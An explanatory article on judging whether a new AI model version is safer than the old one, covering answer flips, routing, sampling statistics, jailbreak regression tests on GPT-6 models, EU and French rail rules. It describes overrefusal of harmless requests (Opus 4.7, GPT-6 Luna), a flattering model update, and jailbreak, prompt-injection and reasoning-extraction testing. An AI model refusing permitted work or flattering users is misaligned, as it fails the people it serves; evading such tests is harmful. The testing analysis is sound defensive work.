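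The adapter helped most when the two versions were about equally good. On a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed the accuracy, but the new model got 10.3% of all questions wrong that the old one had got right. With the adapter, this fell to 6.1% and accuracy rose by almost seven points. Imitating the old model helped little when the new one was much stronger. For an update of Microsoft's Phi 1 on school mathematics, the adapter removed only 2% of these new errors and lowered accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases. In a safety policy, it could likewise preserve harmful behavior that the update would have removed.

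Others have tried to rule out flips altogether. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts that Xie and colleagues first required the flip rate to be zero or below a fixed constant, then relaxed that limit into an extra term in the training objective. Safe RLHF similarly replaced a rule for every reply with a limit on the average. Flips have persisted since then. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that learn new categories, which crowd the old ones and cause more flips. On ImageNet, its method cut flips from 9.2% to 6.0% of images.

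### Flips in every update

Sheng and Lu measured flips in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one answer per question at temperature zero. They treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the jump was so large. The table covers the other five updates on five of their six tests: MMLU-Pro, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and two sets of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each entry gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

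| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +7.5; 5.2% | +1.2; 12.0% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +23.6; 20.0% | +6.1; 19.8% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +1.8; 55.2% | +13.0; 23.3% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +19.6; 6.1% | +6.1; 10.4% | +8.5; 11.7% |
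| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +32.0; 17.7% | +18.3; 25.4% | +15.0; 12.9% |

The average rose in 24 of the 25 entries, but none shows per-case dominance. Even Gemma 2, which gained 35.6 points on school mathematics, failed 32 problems that its predecessor had solved.

On MMLU-Pro, the flips made up 9.2% of all questions for the Llama update and 12.2% for the Qwen update. Cacioli found similar shares of reliably worsened questions, 10.3% and 12.7%, although the two studies used different selections of questions and different methods. Llama's average, however, rose by 1.6 points in Cacioli's test and fell by 0.6 in Sheng and Lu's. When gains and losses nearly cancel, details of the test can determine whether the average rises or falls.

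### Predicting which answers will flip

A developer who could predict which requests the new version would get wrong could handle them differently. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a program could compute while the model is running. Some came from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model assigns to that same answer.

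Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that didn't flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model got right, and in actual use nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks the many questions that both versions get wrong.

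No signal worked on every type of task. Confidence was best for multiple-choice questions and usually sufficient for school mathematics, while comparisons between the versions added most for programming and harder mathematics. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Flips were not simply the questions the old model had found hard, and on HumanEval its confidence was nearly useless for identifying them.

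### Sending risky requests back to the old version

Sheng and Lu then tried routing, which means keeping both versions and sending the requests most likely to flip to the old one. In terms of harm, the combined system has

h(i) = h_old(i) if the router sends case i to the old version, and h_new(i) otherwise.

If the router sends every case on which the new version is worse to the old version, there are no regressions. The combined system then dominates the old version, as long as at least one improved case still goes to the new one. The router doesn't need to be precise, because sending too many requests to the old version gives up improvements but never creates a regression. A perfect router would achieve the lower of the two harms on every case, which no single retrained model is likely to match.

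Real routers miss most of the regressions. In three trials, Sheng and Lu used signals that compare the two versions to choose a tenth of requests to send to the old version. The last two columns are calculated from the repaired flips and the change in accuracy that Sheng and Lu report.

| Update and test | Flips | Repaired by routing | Correct new answers lost | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
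| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 12 | about 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 26 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 5 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma trial gained accuracy, by a net three programs out of 164, but 12 of its 17 flips remained. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse. For the Qwen update, plain confidence would have repaired 18 flips instead of 12.

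Routing also requires ongoing computation and maintenance. The signal in the Gemma trial comes from comparing the two models on the old model's answer, so both have to process every request, including the 90% that go to the new version. The developer must keep the old version in service and maintain its filters. If the update fixed a security weakness, an attacker might learn to write prompts that the router sends back to the old version, which still has it.

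A simpler rule for harmful requests is to refuse whenever either version would. If a refusal is never the more harmful reply, this rule is at least as safe as both versions on every request. But it also repeats every needless refusal that either version makes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* deals with a similar problem in a system that uses one model and can only withhold its answers. It sets the threshold for withholding according to how many originally correct answers would be lost on a separate set of images.

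### The cost of checking every case

Suppose a developer wants to show that a version fails less than 1% of the time on one prompt. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes about 3,000 such runs.

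For 1,000 prompts, 300 runs each comes to 300,000 replies. A large developer can run that many, but the 95% confidence applies to each prompt separately. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, the developer needs nearly 1,000 runs without a failure on each prompt, or about a million replies. A good version may also fail the check. If it fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, about 260 of the 1,000 prompts will show at least one failure in 300 runs. Passing the check establishes only an absolute limit on the failure rate, so a version whose failure rate on some prompt rose 50-fold, from 0.001% to 0.05%, would usually pass.

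Comparing the two versions on each prompt produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 2.5% of unchanged cases will flag about 25 of 1,000 even if the candidate is identical to the deployed version, so a rule that blocks a release whenever any single case tests significantly worse would block almost every release. Paired tests of overall rates, like McNemar's test on the GPT-5.6 results, avoid this problem because they make a single comparison across the whole set.

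A Bonferroni correction removes most of the false alarms, but with few runs it also removes nearly all the power. With 1,000 cases and ten runs per version, only a fall from ten safe replies to none would pass the corrected threshold. Ten runs give little power even without the correction. If a prompt never produced a harmful reply before and now produces one 20% of the time, Fisher's test at the 2.5% level has about a 3% chance of detecting the change.

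Testing in two stages is more efficient. The tester runs every case a few times, then collects fresh replies on the cases that look worse. On average, fewer than one of 25 false alarms would reappear in a second test at the same significance level. This makes it practical to find and fix regressions, but it doesn't prove that none remain, because the first stage may have missed some.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of refusals, recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment. It found that a single sample gives the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, while three samples give 95% agreement and ten give 98%. Three to ten samples are enough to tell whether a model usually refuses a request, but they would usually miss a dangerous answer that it gives one time in a hundred.

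### Refusals and harmful answers across versions

Safety researchers seem to have published very little question-by-question data like that collected by Cacioli and by Sheng and Lu. Several studies have given successive versions of a model the same harmful prompts, but they mostly report a rate for each version. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) compared three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same harmful topics and found that the latest tried to persuade users far less often, with drops of around 50 percentage points in categories such as physical violence. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to matched attacks rose in one Claude release and fell again in the next. Neither result shows how many prompts the newer version handled worse.

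Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the harm in the replies. Half the prompts included an image. The share of successful attacks rose from 19% with GPT-4o to 27% with GPT-5, and from 9% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for the Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for the Qwen models.

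From GPT-4o to GPT-5, successful attacks rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% on text alone. If these are shares of prompts, the bounds from the ten-prompt example imply only that between about 65 and 190 of the 726 prompts worked on GPT-5 but not on GPT-4o. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because Ford and colleagues give much lower figures for GPT-4o elsewhere in the paper and different people rated the two generations.

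Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) come closest to a per-case check in *RefusalBench*. They gave 141 prompts about protein design to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each, and compared the refusals prompt by prompt. A third of the prompts concerned harmless human proteins, a third dangerous microbes, and a third toxins or the most tightly controlled organisms. Going by the majority of the five replies, no prompt's result changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

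Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were on harmless prompts, where the refusal rate rose from 33% to 77%. The other two were on prompts about dangerous microbes. All three versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so none could improve on another there. On these majority results, Opus 4.7 dominates Opus 4.6 case by case if every refusal counts as safe, but Opus 4.6 dominates Opus 4.7 if the test covers only the harmless prompts and counts a refusal as a failure. Per-case dominance settles how to combine the cases, but the developer still has to decide what counts as harm in each one.

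Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues consider consistent with a filter that uses a few standard messages. The change may therefore have come from the filter rather than the model, though for a user both are part of the same safety policy.

The sample is also too small to certify any single prompt. Weidener and colleagues ran a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests five times each on every Claude version, and each version refused all 75 times. They calculate that the true refusal rate could still be as low as 95.1%, but that figure pools the 15 requests. For a single request, five refusals rule out only failure rates above 45%.

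## Tests in which every known attack must fail

A prompt that draws a dangerous answer does little damage if hardly anyone types it, but attackers look for prompts that work and reuse them. A prompt that defeats a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. Some tests for jailbreaks come closer to per-case dominance than any other part of the release decisions described so far.

### One weak prompt in a thousand

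Suppose a developer has 1,000 attack prompts. The old version gives a harmful answer to each prompt 2% of the time. The new version always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and never to the other 999. The mean failure rate falls from 2% to 0.1%. Since the scores are pass/fail, the new version also stochastically dominates the old one. It doesn't dominate case by case, because the failure rate on one prompt rises from 2% to 100%.

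An attacker who tries 100 randomly drawn prompts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer from the old version and about a 10% chance with the new one. Once attackers know the weak prompt, they succeed on every try against the new version but still on only 2% of tries against the old one.

An attacker who goes through the list in random order needs about 500 tries on average to find the new version's weak prompt, compared with 50 to get a first harmful answer from the old version. After that, each further harmful answer takes one try instead of 50, so an attacker who wants more than ten needs fewer tries with the new version. Someone who reads the weak prompt on a forum can get a harmful answer on the first try.

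The old version's average is 2% however the prompts are weighted. The new version's average equals the share of attempts that use the weak prompt, so it is worse when that share exceeds 2%. Nobody can determine the share from past traffic, because attackers change their prompts after the release. Deployment simulation has the same problem because it replays messages that people wrote to the old model, including prompts that attackers had adapted to it.

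If the attacker chooses the weights, all the weight goes to the worst case:

max over w of Σ w(i)·h(i) = max over i of h(i)

By this standard the old version scores 2% and the new one 100%. Per-case dominance guarantees that the maximum failure rate on any prompt doesn't rise, but the maximum can also fall without dominance. If the old version always fails on prompt A and never on B, and the new one never fails on A and fails half the time on B, the maximum falls from 100% to 50% even though B got worse. The maximum is also crude because it ignores how many prompts work. Two versions tie if each has a prompt that always works, even if one has a single such prompt and the other has 500, which makes a working prompt much easier to find.

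The new version in the example is still the better one to work on. Running the list once is enough to find its weak prompt, and blocking that prompt would make the new version dominate the old one on all 1,000 prompts. The old version's failures are spread over every prompt, so blocking a single prompt wouldn't fix them. If the developer had to choose a version before making the repair, the better choice would depend on how soon attackers were likely to find the weak prompt and how quickly the developer could respond.

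### Three kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used three kinds of jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra, and they correspond to different meanings of "better".

Regression tests rerun jailbreaks found in earlier testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they are meant to ensure that all those jailbreaks "remain covered". If a candidate must block every attack on the list, the list is a must-pass set. When the deployed version already blocks them all, this requirement is per-case dominance restricted to known attacks, and blocking a hundred new attacks can't make up for letting one old one through. The standard is also absolute, because a candidate that lets a listed attack through fails even if the deployed version does too.

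OpenAI ran these tests with its filters on and found "no material regressions", which does not rule out small ones. The old cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no qualifying result on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A reply that gave only partial help may therefore not have counted as a failure.

The second kind of test measures mean improvement, using the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that the model refuses with the filters off. OpenAI reports this share for five categories, each of which seems to have about 400 prompts.

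| Attacks refused, % | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Astra Pareto-dominates both older models on these categories. It would still fail a test that required it to block every attack, because roughly 34 of the 400 cybersecurity attacks got through. The unweighted mean across the five categories rose slightly, from 28.2% for GPT-5.5 to 29.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although three of the categories got worse.

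In the multi-turn test, an attacker model holds a conversation with the tested model, reads its answers and changes its approach. The attacker has a budget of n attempts, and the tested model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models. This is called worst-of-n scoring, and it's harsher than an ordinary average. If each attempt on harmful request i succeeds with probability h(i), independently of the others, the chance of withstanding all n is

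(1 − h(i))ⁿ

A model that resists 98% of single attempts resists every attempt in a set of 100 only 13% of the time. But if a tester averages this all-or-nothing score over many requests, the result is still a mean.

### What a larger budget reveals

Worst-of-n scoring penalizes occasional failures on many requests much more than constant failure on a few. Suppose two models each fail 10% of attempts across ten requests. One fails 10% of the time on every request, and the other always fails on one request and never on the rest. With 20 attempts per request, the first model scores 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the second scores 90%.

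The same scoring, applied to the 1,000 prompts with 100 repeats of each, gives the old version 13% and the new version 99.9%, even though one prompt always beats the new version. But an attacker who can switch prompts could use 1,000 attempts to try each one once, and would be certain to beat the new version and almost certain to beat the old one. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers are closer to this attacker because they change strategy, but a reader should always ask whether n attempts means n repeats of one attack or n different attacks.

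Comparing results at several numbers of attempts helps to show whether attacks have a small chance of working in every scenario or always work in a few. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect an agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If all scenarios were equally hard, Astra's figure would correspond to a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who made more attempts would succeed in many more scenarios. If the attacks instead always worked in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the figure would be 8.5% after one attempt and would not rise with more.

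Outside testers have found large differences between models on this kind of score. In January 2026, *A Safety Report* compared five models on "worst-case safety", which presumably counts a case as safe only if every attack on it fails. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 82%, while Doubao 1.8 scored 12% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4%. Models often resisted fixed attack templates but failed against attackers that worked over several turns, so a good result on a fixed set may be weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

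Even thousands of failed attacks leave some doubt. The software developer Simon Willison describes an experiment in which people emailed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. If they were independent draws from one population of attacks, they would rule out an average success rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence, but an untried attack could still work every time. Despite the result, Willison advises against relying on such resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage, which seems right.

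### The jailbreak regressions in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's early tests. OpenAI responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, and then released them.

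Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but describes it as only partly mitigated. If that is correct, the released models were still somewhat easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, the model they replaced. A strict veto on regressions would then have kept GPT-6 Astra in use, just as OpenAI had kept it instead of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Moving a refusal boundary differs from repairing a weakness because it also blocks legitimate requests near the boundary. OpenAI had separately tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help because the new models were more capable, and it acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws. Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. Moving the boundary also creates a new safety policy, so the developer should rerun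 the whole must-pass set and its tests on harmless requests.

The higher capability makes the regression more serious. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If jailbreaks succeeded equally often on both models and a jailbroken model kept its full ability, successful browser attacks would be 1.7 times as common with GPT-6.2 Astra. The jailbreak success rate would have to fall by about 41% to keep the number of successful attacks constant. A rule that the candidate must be no easier to jailbreak than the deployed version is therefore too weak when the candidate can do more harm once jailbroken.

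Resistance to other attacks improved greatly in the same release. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which they could use to train a rival model. On average, these attacks worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but only 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger safeguards. A single "robustness" score combining both kinds of attack could easily have risen while jailbreak resistance fell. Protecting the hidden reasoning keeps a competitor or criminal from copying the model's skills, but it doesn't protect people from the harm a jailbroken model can do.

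### Attacks collected from the old version

Developers usually build attack sets from failures they have already seen, which favours the new version. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 attacks on two equally vulnerable versions. Each version fails on 500, and the failures are independent, so 25 attacks succeed against both. The old version scores 0% on a set made of its own 500 failures, while the new version scores 95%. The set omits the 475 attacks that succeed only against the new version. If the tester had collected the new version's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

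Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, but some bias remains without that assumption. If 300 of the 500 attacks beat both versions, the new version still scores 40% against 0%. Chance adds to the bias. An attack that beats the old version one time in five may enter the set because it worked once, even though the old version would block it in four out of five reruns. Rerunning the old version removes the error due to chance but not the rest of the bias, because the set still omits attacks that beat only the new version.

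OpenAI's fixed set has this bias. The attacker models, including an automated one called GPT-Red, were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to score low for that reason. The cybersecurity gap between GPT-5.6 Sol (59%) and Astra (91.5%) is therefore larger than a fresh attacker would find. The bias can also distort comparisons between the older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused half as many of the high-risk biology attacks as GPT-5.5, which could mean that Sol was weaker or that more of the attacks had been written to beat it.

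A fairer comparison gives attackers the same budget against each version and pools the attacks they find. With independent failures, the pooled set in the example has 975 attacks, and each version blocks 475 of them, or 49%, so the comparison correctly shows a tie. Pooling takes more work because the tester has to attack the candidate from scratch, and it still depends on the attackers being equally good at attacking both versions.

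The bias matters much less for a must-pass set, because the developer wants to know whether the old weaknesses are still fixed, and the old version's failures are the right cases for checking that. A 99% pass rate on those cases is not evidence that the candidate is safer overall.

### Known attacks, training and fresh attackers

A must-pass set can't contain an attack that nobody has found yet. Astra, for example, passed the regression tests, and systematic variations on the old attacks produced no successful exploits. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added protections against them and kept testing.

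Testers have reason to keep the old attacks while searching for new ones, because attackers keep using a jailbreak for as long as it works, and an update can reopen a weakness that an earlier one had closed. Each new attack they find can go into the next must-pass set, much as programmers add a test for each bug they fix. The set then grows with each release, and so does the number of repeated runs needed to catch attacks that work only occasionally.

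Fresh searches also take a lot of computing. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 23 years, counting only the replies of the model under attack. Much of the internal search used the model's reasoning and OpenAI's confidential safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't see. Four private companies also attacked Astra, with feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The internal and outside results may differ because of access or effort, but the difference shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists.

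If a developer trains a model to refuse every prompt in the set, a perfect score shows only that those prompts no longer work. Similar ones may still work. A failure on such a set is still informative, and alarming. For evidence of wider resistance, the developer needs attackers whose prompts it didn't use in training.

Half of OpenAI's fixed set came from an attacker it had kept out of training. Even if every cybersecurity attack that beat Astra came from that half, Astra would still have refused 83% of the held-out attacks, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. OpenAI also held out the multi-turn attackers, which it describes as quite different from those used in training. But if a held-out attacker was also trying to beat older models, the selection bias remains, and only new attacks aimed at the candidate remove it.

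### Passing by refusing too much

A model that refused every request would pass any test that requires every known attack to fail. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-6 family, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, more than GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, found a similar trade-off when it tested GPT-6 Astra. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Neither system Pareto-dominates the other on this test, although OpenAI claimed a Pareto improvement on its own prompts.

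Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how common and how dangerous the harmful requests are. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests and about 366 more harmless ones than Sol out of every 10,000, or about 22 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. A developer could reasonably accept this for requests that might help someone make a pathogen, but hardly for requests about picking a lock.

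One remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless request on the same subject and in a similar form. The model passes a pair only if it refuses the attack and answers the harmless request, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. A model that refuses 95% of the attacks and answers 95% of the harmless requests passes between 90% and 95% of the pairs, depending on how often it makes both mistakes in the same pair.

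A developer can also use the pairs to list the harmless requests that the deployed version answers and the candidate refuses, as Weidener and colleagues did for protein design. The developer need not block a release over every new refusal, since a needless refusal usually does less harm than a working jailbreak. But if a whole group of legitimate users, such as people who test their own companies' software for flaws, would lose help they rely on, the developer can see this before the release and offer them separate access.

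## Rules for replacements in the EU's AI code, French rail and driverless cars

OpenAI largely set its own rules for the releases described so far and published few of its thresholds. There are also written standards for replacing one system with another in AI and transport. The European Union's code of practice for AI has a test for whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. French law requires new trams and metros to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that the state license driverless cars only if they do less harm than human drivers.

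| | EU AI code | French trams and metros | German proposal for driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An earlier model whose risks the developer considers acceptable | The existing system or a comparable one, adjusted for current good practice | Human driving |
| What the rule compares | Benchmark scores and known differences, for one risk at a time | The safety of the whole system | Total harm |
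| Tolerance | A "negligible" error and minor gains in capability | None on the total, but some hazards may grow | None stated |
| Who may end up worse off | Anyone whose loss isn't part of a large-scale risk | People exposed to a hazard that grows | Anyone, if total harm falls |

### The EU test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models and their "systemic risks", meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Developers must always assess four of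 these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Under the EU's AI code, a developer may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable in absolute terms, with a safety margin. The developer sets and justifies the criteria itself. Comparison with an earlier model determines how much scrutiny the new one gets, and a model that fails the comparison can still be released after a full assessment.

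The earlier model must be a "safe reference model". It qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has received its report. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions.

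1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

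Lower scores are better because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, so the test is very different from a comparison of refusal rates. GPT-6 Astra resisted far more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but was much better at hacking, so it would have been very unlikely to pass the test for cyberattack risk with Sol as the reference model. Weaker safeguards count against the new model under the third condition, but stronger ones can't make up for a large rise in benchmark scores.

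The test is closest to Pareto dominance among the four definitions, but it allows a small tolerance and doesn't require the new model to improve on anything. Suppose the reference model scores 40% and 30% on two biology benchmarks. A new model that scores 45% and 5% fails, although its average is ten points lower. A new model that scores 40% and 30% passes, even if it correctly answers some dangerous questions that the reference model got wrong and misses as many that the reference model got right. The third condition would exclude this model only if the developer had compared the answers, because it covers only known differences.

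### What a model gains by passing

A developer must normally bring in independent outside evaluators before releasing a model, and afterwards give some of them free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the new model passes for a particular risk, the developer can skip both steps for that risk. It also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer need not send the AI Office the updated report otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. It must still send the AI Office an initial report and justify its claim that the model passed.

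Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the purpose using the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This sensibly saves work on smaller versions of the same model. Models like Terra and Luna, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, might benefit. A new flagship usually won't pass, because developers build flagships to be more capable.

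The weak point is that a developer can use its own tests to excuse itself from outside evaluation. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they find differences the developer doesn't know about, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for attacks on outside software.

The code seems to prevent small losses from adding up across versions, as they did in some of OpenAI's category scores. A new model can serve as a reference for later ones only after the full assessment, which seems to rule out a model that skipped parts of it, though the code doesn't address that case directly. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to give those models the full assessment.

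Most harms to individual users fall outside the test. A model that gives worse advice about cold medicine isn't a systemic risk, and one that flatters people usually isn't either. But the chapter lists public mental health among the things developers should consider when they identify risks, so an update that encouraged delusions on a large enough scale might count.

### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

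The European Commission had listed no amendment to the chapter by September 2026. Its *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to reviewing the code at least every two years and allows it to issue guidance in the meantime. The AI Office doesn't seem to have explained what counts as a "negligible" error or a "material" increase in risk.

The AI Office has commented on a different kind of comparison, in which the baseline is a competitor's model. Some developers' safety frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the AI Office insisted that developers use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright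 obligations*. The caution is justified because such a baseline lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine developers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms partly depend on the developers' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make a developer's choices visible without dictating them. The objection applies to the similarly-safe test, in which the developer decides which benchmarks are relevant and how large an error is negligible. Requiring developers to publish a non-inferiority margin for each benchmark before testing would partly address this objection.

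### GAMAB in French and European rail

Railway engineers call the French rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". French law now uses GAME, which replaces "as good" with "equivalent". STRMTG, the French state's safety service for ropeways, trams and metros, explains the rule in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Anyone who builds or modifies a system must keep the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems. STRMTG traces this duty for urban transport to a 2003 decree.

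EN 50126, the European standard for the reliability and safety of railways, also presents GAMAB as one way to set an acceptable level of risk. Two others are the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable and a German limit on how much a technical system may add to a person's risk of death. The standard's second part, *EN 50126-2:2017*, gives guidance on assessing risk and accepting a system as safe. Under European law, Global Railway Review explains, a country assessing a significant change to a railway can apply written codes of practice or use GAMAB to compare the new system with an equivalent one. If neither is possible, it must estimate the risk explicitly.

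In its simplest form, GAMAB compares two totals. Let f(j) be the number of accidents a year from hazard j and c(j) the average number of people seriously injured in each. The total risk is

R = Σ f(j)·c(j)

and the new system passes if R_new ≤ R_old. Suppose a city replaces its trams with new ones that brake better but have doors that close faster.

| Serious injuries a year | Old trams | New trams |
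|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians hit by a tram | 6 | 3 |
| Passengers caught in a door | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

The new trams pass because the total falls by one, although door injuries double. This rule is mean improvement, except that a tie also passes. A Pareto test with one metric per hazard would reject the new trams.

### Limits on what "globally" allows

STRMTG does not accept every such trade. It distinguishes individual accidents, such as hitting a pedestrian, from collective ones, such as derailments, collisions and fires. A lower risk of individual accidents can't make up for inadequate protection against collective ones, because collective accidents are more severe and the public reacts to them more strongly. Suppose the second hazard in the table were derailment. The old trams derail once every ten years and injure 20 people each time, an average of two injuries a year. The new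 ones derail once every five years, an average of four. The totals are still 8 and 7, but STRMTG would not allow the better braking to offset the extra derailments. It states no rule against the reverse, offsetting more individual accidents with fewer collective ones.

A builder also may not count the benefit of getting people out of cars. Trams are generally safer than cars, so a new line could save lives even if it were more dangerous than every existing tram line. STRMTG rules this argument out because accepting it would inevitably make future systems less safe. An AI developer could similarly argue that its new model, though less safe than the last one, is still safer than whatever its users would otherwise use.

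STRMTG doesn't think a calculation alone can justify the safety of a whole transport system, since too many factors interact. The builder also has to show that it has identified the risks and taken suitable measures against them. Showing that each component is safe isn't enough either, because components can be dangerous in combination, as the changes to GPT-4o were in April 2025.

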